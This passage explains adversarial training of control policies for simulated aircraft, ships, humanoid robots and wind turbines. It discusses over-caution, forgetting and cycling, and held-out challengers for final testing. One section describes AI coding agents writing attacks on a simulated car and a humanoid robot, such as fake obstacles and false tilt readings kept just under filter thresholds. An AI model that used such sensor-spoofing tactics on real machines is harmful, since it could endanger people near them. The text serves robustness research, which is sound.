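Developers can also train the policy and the challenger in turn, as Pinto and colleagues did in 2017, instead of repairing a finished policy. Later researchers have applied this method to more realistic machines. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to keep a small simulated aircraft on its path. The challenger altered the numbers that determine the aerodynamic forces on the aircraft, and the researchers used flight data to limit how much and how quickly it could change them. The resulting controller was more robust than controllers trained with random changes to the same numbers.

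Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the G1's policy and training their selective challenger, which attacks only at vulnerable moments. They tested the resulting policy on a real robot, with 20 trials on each type of ground.

| Ground | Success after training with random disturbances | Success after training with selective attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
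| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all 100 trials, successes rose from 64 to 90, a difference too large to attribute to chance. No challenger was active in these trials, so they show that adversarial training can improve ordinary performance on a real machine. In simulation, the new policy also succeeded in 95.7% of trials against a challenger that had defeated the older policy every time. The paper doesn't describe training a fresh challenger against the finished policy, so the policy's worst-case success rate could be much lower.

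### Over-caution

A policy can become harder to defeat by becoming worse at its job. A robot that barely moves seldom falls, and a ship that turns away from all traffic seldom breaks a traffic rule.

A policy's caution depends partly on the share of its training episodes that contain attacks. Suppose a slower gait loses a robot 2 points in an ordinary episode and gains it 30 points in an attacked one, and the robot can't tell the two apart. If 5% of episodes contain attacks, the slower gait loses an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points per episode and gains 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the policy doesn't learn it. If 20% contain attacks, the slower gait loses 1.6 points and gains 6, so the policy learns it. The robot will then walk slowly in service too, where attacks may be extremely rare.

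Shi and colleagues warn that attacking too large a share of episodes can make a policy over-conservative. The timing of attacks also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared their selective challenger with one that attacked at every step. As the attacks got stronger, policies trained under constant attack got worse at walking undisturbed, and eventually did worse than a policy trained with random disturbances. Selective attacks did less harm because they left the robot alone while it was stable.

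Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, give a clear example of this drawback. They trained a simulated ship to reach a goal while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions. Throughout training, an optimiser searched for movements of a second ship that would make the first one break a rule. The second ship also had to obey the rules, so that any violation would be the first ship's fault. These scenarios replaced the oldest ones in a training pool of 1,024.

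The researchers tried three optimisers, which gave similar results, and compared them with training in random traffic. The table shows the results in 10,000 new scenarios with random traffic.

| | Random training | Training with the search |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which a rule applied | 21% | 33–38% |
| Rule obeyed when it applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| All scenarios with a violation | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
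| Ship reached its goal | 75% | 44–47% |

When a rule applied, the retrained ships broke it about half as often. But they also got into more situations where a rule applied, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only slightly. The share in which the ship didn't reach its goal more than doubled. In example routes, the retrained ships made larger evasive turns, especially when crossing or overtaking. A shipping company might accept some delay in exchange for safer encounters, but it would need more than the compliance rate to decide.

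In a further test on 10,000 difficult scenarios, ships trained with the search obeyed the applicable rule about 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the others. However, these scenarios came from the training pools and had been generated against ships at many stages of training, so the test didn't search for new failures in the finished ships.

### Forgetting and cycling

When both sides keep learning, the policy can lose old skills as it learns new ones. If it loses its defence against an earlier attack, the challenger can return to that attack, and the two sides may cycle as self-play does in rock-paper-scissors.

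Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, studied this problem with two simulated turbines, one behind the other. By turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind, a controller can steer its wake past the rear one and increase their total power. The challenger adds errors to the sensors, such as up to 10° in wind direction. The researchers compared three ways of training:

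- In an arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest challenger.
- With a pool, it trains against a random choice of all earlier challengers and ordinary sensor noise.
- In simultaneous self-play, the controller and the challenger learn at the same time.

In the arms race, the controllers clearly forgot earlier skills. After one round, the controller could no longer cope with ordinary sensor noise, and after a later round, it could no longer work with accurate sensors. The pool gave the best results with accurate sensors in nearly every round, as one would expect if old opponents help to preserve old skills. But after the eighth round, it too produced controllers that did badly with accurate sensors. The challengers also forgot skills, and in both the arms race and the pool, later challengers did less harm to a standard controller than the first one had.

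Quick and colleagues think it likely that none of the three methods will ever converge, so a developer can't assume that the last version is the best. The most robust controller in the study came from the seventh round of the arms race. Against the strongest challengers from each method, its worst result was 7.9% more power than the turbines would produce without steering. A controller trained only with random sensor noise lost 39% in its worst case.

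These figures come from only five wind conditions, and the researchers warn that a different random start would almost certainly give different results. They also chose the challengers for their strength against many controllers, so the 7.9% doesn't come from a dedicated re-attack. The challengers from the arms race consistently dominated the controllers they had trained against.

Quick and colleagues detected the forgetting by testing every controller against every challenger, and also with accurate sensors and ordinary noise. Tseng and colleagues made a similar comparison in Go and found that later versions generally beat earlier opponents. Testing against only the latest opponent would not have shown that one system forgot and the other generally did not.

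### Programs that AI agents rewrite

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and put protective software around it. In an October 2026 study, Benaharon and colleagues had AI coding agents write both the attacks and the defences. Five attacking agents and one defending agent revised their programs over eight rounds, using the results and their opponents' code from the previous round. The programs acted on two existing simulated systems, a car driven by Autoware and a G1 with a fixed walking policy.

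The car had to drive 60 metres along an empty road. In all five matches of the second round, false obstacles, zero speed limits and stop requests kept it from reaching the goal. The defending agent then wrote a recovery driver that could bypass these messages and control the car directly, and the car reached the goal in all five matches of the third round. But the recovery driver switched itself off whenever another program sent commands on the same channel. In the fourth round, an attack program deliberately sent such commands, and the car crashed. Over all 40 matches, the car reached the goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and crashed or left the road 6 times.

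The humanoid's defence filtered suspicious sensor readings. One attack slowly increased a false reading of the robot's tilt, starting with values small enough to pass the filter. The defending agent lowered the largest tilt the filter would accept from 0.35 to 0.22 radians (about 20° to 13°), and the robot then completed two of its three walks. Later attacks kept other false readings just inside the filter's limits. Against attacks that stopped an undefended robot, the defended robot completed its walk in 11 of 90 runs.

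These defences solved particular problems but didn't make either system reliably secure. Benaharon and colleagues recommend testing each new defence against past attacks, since a change that stops one attack may undo protection against another. Each system went through the eight rounds only once, so the results don't show how often such a process would succeed.

The last round also fell short of a full re-attack. Both sides wrote their programs at the same time, so the final attacks responded to the seventh defence, not the eighth. A ninth round of attacks alone would have been a fairer test of the final defence.

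### A challenger kept out of training

A final test needs a challenger that was not used to train the policy, because the policy may have learned to handle only the old challengers, even if there were many of them. The new challenger must also train against the version intended for release, since fine-tuning can remove one weakness and expose another.

It is useful to start some new challengers from an old one and others from scratch. An old challenger already targets roughly where the policy was weak, so fine-tuning it quickly checks whether the repair covers close variations. Challengers that start further away are more likely to find something different. Tseng and colleagues discovered the gift attack by starting from an early challenger that had not yet learned to use rings.

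Reusing the challenger's old training settings can make the attack on a repaired policy too weak. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied challengers that add small errors to a policy's observations. They found that the settings that produce the strongest challengers against one policy often work badly against another. A repaired policy may therefore appear robust only because the testers kept settings that suited the old one. Andam and colleagues tested each policy against 2,328 trained challengers, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work.

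Few developers could afford that many for a large simulation, but a single failed re-attack is weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose the policy has a weakness that each training run has a 20% chance of finding. Five independent runs would all miss it 33% of the time, and it would take 14 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. If the method can't find the weakness at all, more runs won't help, so some of the challengers should use a different search method or reward.

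The developers should also rerun the ordinary tests, with no challenger, to check for forgetting and over-caution. If they repair the policy again using a failure found by the final challenger, that challenger's attacks become part of the training data, so the next version will need a new challenger for its final test.
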